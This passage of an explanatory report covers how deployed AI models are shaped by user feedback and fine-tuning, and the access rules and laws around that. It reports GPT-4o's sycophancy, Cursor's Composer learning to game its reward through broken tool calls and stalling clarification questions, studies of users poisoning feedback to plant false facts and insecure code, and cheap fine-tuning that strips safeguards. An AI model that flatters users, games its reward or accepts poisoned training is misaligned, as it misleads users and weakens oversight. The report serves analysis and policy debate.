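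Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) studied BlenderBot 3's real users in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. About 30% of them held adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages, though much of the feedback in those conversations still seemed genuine. Ratings were unreliable even without bad intent. Paid reviewers rated as good 46% of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate.

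The researchers used the ratings to train a reward model, which predicts whether people will consider a reply good. Trained on about 94,000 ratings from the public, it was right 80.7% of the time. Removing ratings from suspicious users raised this to 82.0%. Using about 23,000 ratings from people paid to check a sample of messages helped far more, giving 88.8%. Combining these with the filtered public ratings gave 89.2%.

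In experiments with a smaller version of the chatbot, training it to imitate users' messages lowered the share of replies that the reward model scored as good from 83.3% to 79.0%. Training it on its earlier replies, each labeled by the reward model, raised the share to 90.4%. The second method's score is somewhat inflated because the same reward model labeled the training data and graded the results. For the full-sized model, Xu and colleagues used human evaluators, who judged 94.4% of the new version's replies to be good, compared with 85.3% of the original's. Improving the shared model with user input took Meta about ten months and a large amount of paid checking.

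### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o went wrong without any trolling by users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal favoured agreeable answers. The company believes that this signal and other changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

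The other changes concerned memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not say how much of the fault came from the ratings. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed more of the problem to a focus on short-term feedback. The programmer Willison (2025) called that statement "relatively thin" and compared the later, longer explanation to a good report on a service outage.

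OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. The results of its automated behaviour tests mostly looked good, but OpenAI did not measure sycophancy in any of the tests it uses to decide whether a model can launch. A small group of users tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and they seemed to like it. This test counts thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so it was a poor check on a model trained to earn them.

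Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company launched it anyway because its metrics were good, and later called that the wrong decision.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Finished the release |
| Saturday and Sunday, April 26–27 | Watched early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was not acceptable |
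| Late Sunday, April 27 | Changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| Monday, April 28 | Began the rollback to the previous version |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Completed the rollback for free users overnight, with paying users to follow that day |

Changing the instructions was quick and removed much of the harm. Replacing the model took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The last step in the table comes from The Decoder (2025), citing a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

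Some people therefore had the flattering version for about five days. The rollback also removed any improvements in the update, including the work on memory and fresher data. It could not undo the effects of advice people had already followed, and OpenAI gave no figures for how many people may have done so.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the measurements look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. Its first statement had promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction when using feedback.

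Meta's filters would have been little help here, because they detect users whose ratings are dishonest or careless, and people who gave a thumbs up to a flattering answer may have meant it. The remedy is to change how much the ratings count and to test for the behaviour they might reward. Tay's operators, by contrast, needed to recognise a group of people acting in bad faith.

### Could a few users shift a shared model on purpose?

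*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a service that trains on its users' feedback, and found that one malicious user with no special access could make lasting changes that affected everyone. Providers have some reason to expect one person's ratings to have little effect, because millions of other people's ratings dilute them and users rate text that the model wrote instead of supplying their own.

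The changes went beyond tone and style. The researchers got models to assert invented facts, repeat false financial news and write insecure code. A few hundred interactions were enough, and the models' scores on a standard test of general ability hardly changed. The effect appeared with two training methods.

To find the upper limit, the researchers also put false examples directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do. With 200 such examples among 2,000, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of answers to open questions. Its general-ability score fell from 63.2% to 62.9%.

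The main experiments used models with 7 billion weights, and false material made up a tenth of the data in the test just described. A large provider collects far more honest feedback than that, which would protect it if the damage depends on the share of bad examples rather than their number. Hillel and colleagues cite evidence from other kinds of training that the number matters more. If so, 200 bad examples might do as much damage among a million as among 2,000. If the share matters more, an attacker would need about 100,000 in a million.

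Other research differs on how much false preference data an attack needs. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes tests on a wide range of models in which small amounts changed behaviour. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), however, cites a theoretical analysis which found that an attacker may need to add many false preferences. It also notes that preferences affect a model less directly than numerical rewards do, so the result of an attack is harder to predict.

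### Assistants that learn from use in 2026

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers freeze a frontier model's weights when they deploy it, so praising a big chat assistant's answer does not change the model. The article calls this a good thing for now, because bad actors could easily corrupt a model that updated after every piece of feedback, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its earlier training.

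User feedback reaches these models only through later versions, such as the five major updates to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in the year before it rolled back a sycophantic update. Each candidate went through automated tests, expert testing and a small A/B test before release to all users. OpenAI did not mention any filter for malicious ratings in its two statements about the sycophantic update.

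In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company behind Cursor, a code editor, retrains its coding model, Composer, on live use and can release a new version every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates this description to March 2026. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become much worse.

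In A/B tests, this training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The training also taught the model two bad habits. One was making broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any example with a broken call, so the model was never penalized for making one. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

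Composer's second habit was putting off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. It learned to do this because the reward depended partly on the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Without a correction, the rate of edits would have fallen steeply, but Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring data and changed the reward. As with GPT-4o, users had behaved normally, and the problem was how the company scored their behaviour.

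Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, also learns from use. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next one took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28% more often.

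Neither of Cursor's descriptions mentions a filter for people who mislead the model on purpose. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so one person contributes very little, but Hillel and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on dilution alone. Frequent releases also complicate a rollback. Restoring the version from five hours ago is easy and would lose little, but if a fault took as long to recognise as GPT-4o's, a company on Composer's schedule could have released more than a dozen versions by then and would have to work out which was the last good one.

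Such rapid retraining may stay unusual for a while. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* expects many companies to start with systems that save useful memories and propose changes to their own instructions for a person to approve, because these changes are cheaper and easier to reverse. It argues that companies need good answers on poisoned data, testing and rollback before they let a deployed model's weights change routinely.

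### Changes that nobody notices

These cases show how user input can make a shared assistant go wrong but, like the records of fraud, they do not show how often this happens. OpenAI withdrew one of the five major GPT-4o updates it had counted by then, but five is too small a sample to give a reliable failure rate, and the other four may have had faults too slight for anyone to complain about.

Both faults were easy to see, because Tay posted on Twitter and GPT-4o's flattery could appear in almost any conversation. If malicious feedback taught an assistant to recommend one fraudulent investment firm, only people who asked about investments would be likely to see it, and most of them would have no reason to suspect the model had changed. General tests would probably miss it too, as they did in the simulation.

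No case here is a documented example of malicious users changing a live assistant's weights through their ratings. It is unclear whether Tay's weights changed, and nobody has suggested that the people who rated GPT-4o's answers were acting together.

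## Access rules, contracts and law on user fine-tuning

Providers can also limit harmful training by deciding who may train a model and on what terms. In 2026, customers lost access to fine-tuning for many closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, and Amazon has retired the only Claude model that its customers could train. Meanwhile, several companies have made it easier to train open-weight models.

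### OpenAI's closure

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027.

A fine-tuned model stops working when OpenAI retires its base model. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on January 14, 2027. These are the model families OpenAI lists for fine-tuning, so a customer who trains a model on January 5 can use it for only nine days. Some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a retired model, but OpenAI doesn't say whether that includes fine-tuned versions.

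OpenAI announced the January 14 date on October 14, three months ahead. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It has not explained the shorter notice or said whether that exception applies.

Other fine-tuned models were shut down earlier. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) listed GPT-4.1 nano and a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo among the models due to be shut down that day, along with any models customers had fine-tuned from them.

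OpenAI explained the closure in an email to developers but not in its public notice. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the company as saying that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. Prompting had become cheaper and faster, so OpenAI was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". Neither the notice nor the quoted part of the email mentions abuse, so the closure is not evidence that OpenAI had found much of it.

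Outsiders have suggested other motives. In the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant whom Sawers quotes, thinks that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with giving a strong model good instructions and tools. Demand may also have fallen because OpenAI offered few models to train. A customer said in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that by May the only choices were GPT-4.1 models for supervised fine-tuning and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning.

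Customers can't take their fine-tuned models with them because the weights stay on OpenAI's servers. They can only reuse their training files on another model. tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model to a private version of someone else's software, which is cheap to create but expensive to keep up to date.

### What other companies offer

Anthropic doesn't offer fine-tuning through its own public API, according to Shankaran, the founder of the AI company CallSphere. Amazon Bedrock began offering it in November 2024 for Claude 3 Haiku, a small, inexpensive model. At the time, Bedrock was the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024).

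That option closed with little publicity. Amazon accepts no new fine-tuning jobs for a model once it enters the "Legacy" stage before retirement, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Claude 3 Haiku entered that stage on March 10, 2026 in Oregon, the only region where customers could fine-tune it, and Amazon retired it there on September 10. Sawers still listed Claude on Bedrock as an option in May, but by Amazon's dates, customers had been unable to start new jobs for two months.

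Other models on Bedrock are also being phased out. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists 15 models. By December, nine of them had entered the Legacy stage or reached end of life, including all seven of Meta's Llama models. The remaining six are Amazon's, and four of them generate text.

In March 2026, Amazon's SageMaker AI service started offering 12 more open-weight models for fine-tuning, with 1.5 billion to 120 billion parameters, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). One is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Bedrock also offers reinforcement fine-tuning for a smaller model in the same family, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. OpenAI's customers can therefore still fine-tune an OpenAI model on another company's service, but not one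 of OpenAI's closed models.

On December 1, Amazon (2026) released the weights of Ergo, a model for software development and office tasks, and promoted the freedom to customise it. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises hosted training that produces "custom models you own" from the Chinese open-weight models Qwen, GLM and Kimi.

| Company | What customers can train | Who can hold the trained weights |
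|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, for existing active customers until January 6, 2027 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | No Claude model | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| Google | Gemini models, through its Vertex AI cloud service | Google |
| Microsoft | OpenAI models, and some from other developers | Microsoft, at least on its pay-as-you-go service for other developers' models |
| Amazon | Its own Nova models; open-weight models such as gpt-oss and Qwen | Amazon for Nova; anyone for Ergo, which users can train on their own computers |
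| Mistral | Open-weight models such as Large 4, on the user's own computers | The user |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Open-weight models, through Tinker | The customer, for some models |
| Together AI | Open-weight models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi | The customer, according to the company |

The table covers generally available offers. A large customer may be able to negotiate different terms. Microsoft sets its own retirement dates for OpenAI's models, so the January deadlines don't automatically apply to the versions Microsoft offers.

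Customers who switch to an open-weight model don't always get a weaker one. In Amazon's comparison, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. But on software tasks from Amazon's own business, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 and Kimi scored 58.6.

### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit using its services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". They also prohibit illicit activities, circumventing OpenAI's safeguards and "unsolicited safety testing". The same rules apply whether a customer fine-tunes a model or steers it with instructions. Customers who break them may lose access.

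A gang that trains a model on fake bank emails clearly violates these rules. The firm that runs phishing drills might violate them too, because its emails impersonate a bank and deceive their recipients, even though the bank has agreed. OpenAI can grant specific partners exceptions for uses that benefit society, and considers who the partner is and what safeguards it has. The firm would be safer with such an exception in writing. The ban on unsolicited safety testing creates a similar problem for researchers who lack OpenAI's approval and want to measure how easily fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards.

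OpenAI also bars customers from using its models' answers to train a model intended as a substitute for them, because this can transfer the capabilities without the safeguards. The rule covers written training examples as well as scores and rankings for reinforcement learning. It could apply to an honest company that is losing its fine-tuned GPT-4.1 in January and wants to train an open-weight replacement on that model's answers. Unless its agreement with OpenAI allows this, the company would be safer using examples written by its own staff.

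Responsibility is just as broad for users who customise ChatGPT without changing its weights. They can build and share their own versions, called GPTs, by supplying instructions and files. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make the builder solely responsible for that material and for any output based on it. OpenAI may remove a GPT at any time without notice. Users of Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, are also responsible for what the agents do on their behalf, including purchases.

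### Rules for resellers

Since November 20, any service that gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models has needed OpenAI's prior approval. The rule covers model routers and gateways, which pass customers' requests to several companies' models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Approved partners must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. An app does not need approval just because one of its features uses an OpenAI model.

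The approval rule may make enforcement easier, even though a criminal reseller like Kriminal is unlikely to apply for approval and OpenAI's *Business terms* already forbid customers to resell or lease access to their accounts. OpenAI would only have to show that an unapproved service was passing on access, without linking it to a particular fraud. The rule also gives honest routers a reason to check their customers, since they could lose OpenAI's models if they don't. Kriminal reached some of its models through a router, although the suppliers that ThreatDown identified did not include OpenAI.

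In the latest change to its usage policy, in effect since November 12, Anthropic made explicit that people and organisations in unsupported regions may not use Claude, and neither may companies they control. Anthropic calls this a clarification of an existing rule. The rule applies regardless of a customer's intent, so it does not exclude fraudsters in supported regions.

### Rules that follow the weights

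Thinking Machines Lab's acceptable use policy covers its own models' weights and "any modified version", so its ban on scams and phishing still applies after a customer downloads and retrains a model. Customers who let others use the model are responsible for those users' compliance.

The policy's ban on removing safeguards is less clear. It tells users not to "circumvent, disable, or remove measures" built into the models, or to use the models or develop services, "to engage in conduct or generate or manipulate content prohibited by ...". If the last phrase applies only to using the models and developing services, removing safeguards is always a violation. If it also applies to removing safeguards, doing so is a violation only when the purpose is prohibited, and a novelist, for example, could remove a model's tendency to refuse.

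Thinking Machines Lab is much stricter about models it hosts for free research use through other companies' platforms. Its *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* (2026) forbid users to train or fine-tune these models or obtain their weights. The company may suspend a user immediately if the use could be fraudulent, and may end access at any time without notice.

Thinking Machines Lab's terms bar users from training the model directly, but in return for free access, users give the company a permanent right to train its models on their prompts and the answers. Training on these conversations carries the risks of malicious feedback that Hillel and colleagues demonstrated.

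### Enforcement on a server and on a downloaded copy

A provider can enforce its terms on a hosted model without going to court. Every request passes through its computers, so it can refuse a training job, block the finished model or close the account. Its terms usually let it do this on suspicion, which is much easier to establish than a crime. The customer can appeal or sue, but loses access to the model in the meantime.

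The provider can use this power only if it notices the violation, and its checks may miss it. The power also applies only on the provider's own servers. If OpenAI closes the bank-email gang's account, the gang can open one with another provider under a different name or start again with an open-weight model.

Once a user has downloaded a model's weights, the provider cannot cut off access. It would first have to discover that someone was misusing a copy, then identify that person and show that the copy came from its model. It could then sue for breach of contract and ask a court to order the user to stop, though an order would have little effect on an anonymous gang in another country. The provider might also claim copyright infringement, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights, since they are calculated by a computer rather than written by a person.

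Licence terms are more useful against people and companies with something to lose. A model-sharing website can remove a copy if the developer complains, and a cloud company can stop running it for a customer. Legitimate businesses usually obey licences because their clients and insurers expect them to. The terms therefore mostly restrain those unlikely to commit fraud anyway, and the intermediaries that fraudsters may depend on.

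### When a modifier becomes a provider in EU law

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model is the company that develops a model suited to many tasks and puts it on the market. The provider must document the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Without some limit on who counts as a provider, a shop that fine-tuned a model to answer customers' questions and sold access to it might have the same duties as the original developer.

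The European Commission set such a limit in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the modifier doesn't know and can't estimate the original amount, the guidelines substitute one of two fixed figures. For a model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the figure is one third of 10^25 operations, and for other general-purpose models it is one third of 10^23. (The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations.)

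A common estimate of the computing power needed for training is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Processing one token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Suppose a customer fine-tunes a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens, which is roughly 7.5 million words of English. This takes about

6 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^18 operations

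One third of 10^25 is about 3.3 × 10^24, or some 550,000 times the compute the job would use in one pass through the file. With three passes, the threshold would still be about 185,000 times the job's compute. Training only an adapter would reduce the job's compute by about a third, because the service doesn't have to calculate changes to the original weights. To reach the threshold, the customer would need about 5.6 trillion tokens. Even the lower threshold, for models without systemic risk, would require about 56 billion.

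When the original amount is known, the model's size makes almost no difference. Both training runs involve the same number of weights, so the modifier crosses the threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, or more than 5 trillion for a model trained on 15 trillion. Reinforcement fine-tuning uses more computing power per example because the model also has to generate answers, but an ordinary customer's job would still be far below the threshold.

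The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold, which it described as indicative. Only the EU's courts can give a binding interpretation of the Act. Anyone whose modification reaches the threshold generally has to document only the modification, including any new training data, rather than the entire model.

The amount of computing power used is a very poor measure of harm. Qi and colleagues broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten training examples, which would contain a tiny fraction of the 10 million tokens in this example. A gang that trains a model to write scam messages would not become a provider, but a large company that uses trillions of tokens to teach one a new language could.

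The Act's list of prohibited practices is more relevant to that gang. It bans the use of AI systems that deceive or manipulate people into decisions they would not otherwise have made, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. These bans apply regardless of how much training the system received, and they could cover a chatbot that persuades pensioners to hand over their savings. Thinking Machines Lab repeats much of this wording in its acceptable use policy.

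### US state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It regulates developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any used in later fine-tuning. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power themselves, so fine-tuning a model already near or above the threshold does not by itself make someone a frontier developer. The customer in the example used 6 × 10^18 operations, about one 17-millionth of the threshold.

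SB 53 affects user fine-tuning indirectly. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a company that lets customers retrain its models might have to consider what customers could do with the retrained models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This includes theft by deception only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A gang that uses a fine-tuned model to steal a few million dollars is far outside this definition.

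New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is also aimed at large developers of frontier models. Neither law requires a provider to check who its fine-tuning customers are or to screen their training files for fraud.

Some bans in Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since January 2026, depend on what a person intends an AI system to do, however little computing power they use. For example, nobody may develop or deploy a system in a way that intentionally encourages people to harm themselves or commit crimes. Someone who fine-tuned a model for that purpose could break the law with a very small training job. But this ban would rarely apply to fraud, because scams usually persuade victims to hand over their own money, and victims commit no crime by doing so.

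### Fraud law and the person who trains the model

A person who defrauds others with messages written by a model is subject to the same criminal law as someone who writes the messages by hand. In the United States, federal wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property through false statements, an intent to defraud, and an electronic transmission across state or national borders that helps carry out the scheme. Prosecutors don't have to prove that any victim lost money. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, or 30 if the fraud affects a financial institution.

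The most obvious example of a transmission is an email to a victim. Uploading a training file to a provider in another state might also count, because the transmission only has to further the scheme and needn't contain a lie. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the customer already had a fraudulent scheme in mind when uploading the file, and the file alone would rarely prove that.

British law covers preparation more directly. The Fraud Act 2006, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, makes it an offence to possess an "article" for use in fraud, with a maximum sentence of five years. Making, adapting or supplying one carries up to ten years if the person intends it for fraud or knows that it was designed for fraud. The Act defines an article to include any program or data in electronic form. This seems to cover a fine-tuned model, an adapter or a training file, though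 Parliament passed the Act long before such things were common. If so, a gang could commit an offence by training the model, before it sent any emails. A seller who offered custom models for scams, as the advertisement for Luciferus appears to allow, could be liable as a supplier.

The phishing-drill firm could produce an identical adapter without committing either country's offence, because it doesn't intend to defraud anyone. Its contract with the bank and the reports it writes after each drill would help prove this. The firm is therefore safer under fraud law than under OpenAI's usage policies, which prohibit impersonation without mentioning intent. A provider can close an account because the content breaks its rules, whereas a prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt what the customer meant to do.

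A provider's records could supply some of that proof, for example if they show that the customer also asked for advice on moving stolen money. Investigators must also establish who was using the account and whether that person acted freely. A worker in a scam compound may be acting under threat, and the people who planned the fraud may never open an account.

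## Should user fine-tuning be limited, and how?

Fraud law applies once someone can prove what a customer meant to do, but a provider has to decide much earlier whether to let a customer it may know little about train a model. It can refuse all such customers, accept them all and watch for abuse, or choose something in between.

Stanford HAI's 2024 brief argues that user fine-tuning conflicts with the safeguards developers build into their models. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, argues for wide access to closed models, combined with monitoring. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that restricting closed models achieves little now that freely available ones are nearly as good. Saxe and Uren are mainly concerned with hacking, so their arguments apply only partly to fraud.

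### What a limit would achieve

The argument for limits starts with how little it costs to remove a model's safeguards. In 2023, fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to break the safeguards of a closed model, and Stanford HAI concluded that this was as easy and affordable as breaking the safeguards of an open model. If so, a company that keeps its weights private but sells fine-tuning loses much of the safety benefit of keeping them private.

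OpenAI has added safeguards since then, but its checks stopped none of the eight harmful models that Egler and colleagues trained in 2025, so the problem has persisted beyond the model on which researchers first measured it.

Detection is also unreliable. The best auditing agent in that experiment missed more than four in ten harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate. A provider that offers no fine-tuning doesn't have to distinguish a gang's fake bank emails from the ones a firm writes for phishing drills.

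If a provider fails to catch a fine-tuning job meant for fraud, it may still prevent the fraud by monitoring what the finished model writes. Monitoring is less effective against fraud than against most other harms, because a model trained on polite bank emails writes emails that look just as harmless. Some filters also don't check for fraud. Microsoft's default filters, for example, have no category for it.

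Supporters of limits also point out that a provider can withdraw a model it hosts. This is a good reason not to let customers download the weights, but a poor reason to ban hosted training, which is less risky when the provider can remove a harmful model within minutes of discovering it than when the customer can keep the result. Withdrawal doesn't return money that victims have already lost, so its value depends on how soon the provider discovers the misuse.

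Stanford HAI urged developers to invest more in protecting models during fine-tuning, but did not recommend a ban. It advised policymakers to focus on how people use models, on sharing information and on reducing risks, which it considered more important than separate rules for open and closed models.

### What honest users would lose

Most customers probably have legitimate purposes, though no provider has published the share of fine-tuning jobs that are harmful. A ban would deny fine-tuning to these customers in order to stop the rest. OpenAI explained its own closure of fine-tuning by saying that newer models follow instructions so well that fewer customers need it. That may be true of a retailer that wants replies in its house style, but it is less likely to be true of a company that needs a small, cheap model to do one unusual task millions of times.

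Large companies can get around a limit on fine-tuning more easily than small ones. The legal AI company Harvey and the code editor Cursor have started training their own models to depend less on Anthropic and OpenAI, according to 龙's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that draws on reporting by The Information. A three-person company can't do that, but it can rent training for an open-weight model.

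People who work in less common languages would lose more from limits on fine-tuning, because a general model may be poor at their language and instructions can't supply the missing vocabulary. In one experiment, fine-tuning taught a small model to answer questions in Faroese. Checks can also treat these customers unfairly. The auditing agent sometimes gave high risk scores to a harmless model trained on Kashmiri text. A provider could reduce that problem by measuring false positives separately for each language before relying on a check.

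Safety researchers also need access to hosted fine-tuning, because open-weight models let them study its general effects but not whether a particular company's checks work. Qi and colleagues, Betley and colleagues, and Egler and colleagues all used OpenAI's hosted service to show how fine-tuning could weaken or corrupt its models. A provider could make an exception for approved researchers, but it would then be choosing who examines its product, so an independent body might be a better judge of the applications.

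Privacy is a stronger argument against screening customers' training data than against limiting fine-tuning. Screening exposes medical notes and legal documents to the provider's checks, and critics can fairly object to that. A ban on fine-tuning avoids this problem because customers never upload the documents.

Restrictions can also stop people who are trying to prevent harm. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes how the safeguards on two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked a team's security work on its own software. Hugging Face was similarly blocked after OpenAI's agents accidentally attacked it, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Both cases involve models refusing requests rather than limits on fine-tuning, but they show honest users switching to open-weight models when a closed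 one won't help.

An earlier letter in the same newsletter, *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, argues that openness makes AI safer because more people can examine it, and accuses closed-model companies of lobbying to hold back open rivals. The companies do have commercial reasons to restrict access. 龙 notes that Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly compete with their own API customers, and that both want to stop rivals from training models on their models' answers. These motives don't make the safety case for a limit wrong, but they are a reason to ask for evidence of abuse before accepting that a limit is meant for safety.

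### How good the alternatives are

The strongest objection to limits on hosted training is that offenders can use open-weight models instead. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams monitor and block them. Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and attackers can remove their safety training and fine-tune them for their own purposes.

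Records of fraud contradict part of this. The network around Poipet used ordinary ChatGPT accounts for both office work and scams, even though OpenAI could read the conversations. Evidently, many criminals choose convenience over privacy. But those people did not need fine-tuning, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what someone would do after losing access to it.

The better the open-weight models are, the less a displaced offender loses. One of the best is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on September 29, found in tests that the model could build complete exploits on its own. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to attack a computer. Five months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model with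 this ability, and Anthropic had given it only to selected defenders.

In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but always failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, but noted that defenders can use it too.

Anthropic sells a competing closed model, so this comparison suits its interests. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks in its own assessment, published on September 17. Offenders may not need to get past the model's safeguards, because unrestricted versions already circulate online, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), an AI-written French summary of an article in The Decoder.

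The best closed models are still better at cyberattacks than the open-weight GLM-5.3. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 (Baptista and Chen, Reuters, August 2026). In a separate test with a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. GLM-5.3 also completed three of the security company Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but still behind the leading closed ones.

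The gap between open-weight and closed models can be much wider on the hardest steps. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes a joint US and UK evaluation in July of Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. CAISI still found that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, which had been the leading open-weight model for cyber tasks a month before.

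The gap is small when measured in time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model's overall abilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The UK's AISI estimates the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A provider that refuses to let customers train its newest model therefore delays access to a comparable trainable model by roughly half a year.

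All of these tests measure hacking, but fraud usually requires less technical skill. Writing a convincing bank email, for example, doesn't require an exploit. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe predicts that fine-tuned open-weight models will conduct long romance and investment scams in convincing everyday language, with very little human supervision. In the romance-scam simulation, only open-weight models got as far as asking for a bank transfer, which suggests that the basic ability already exists.

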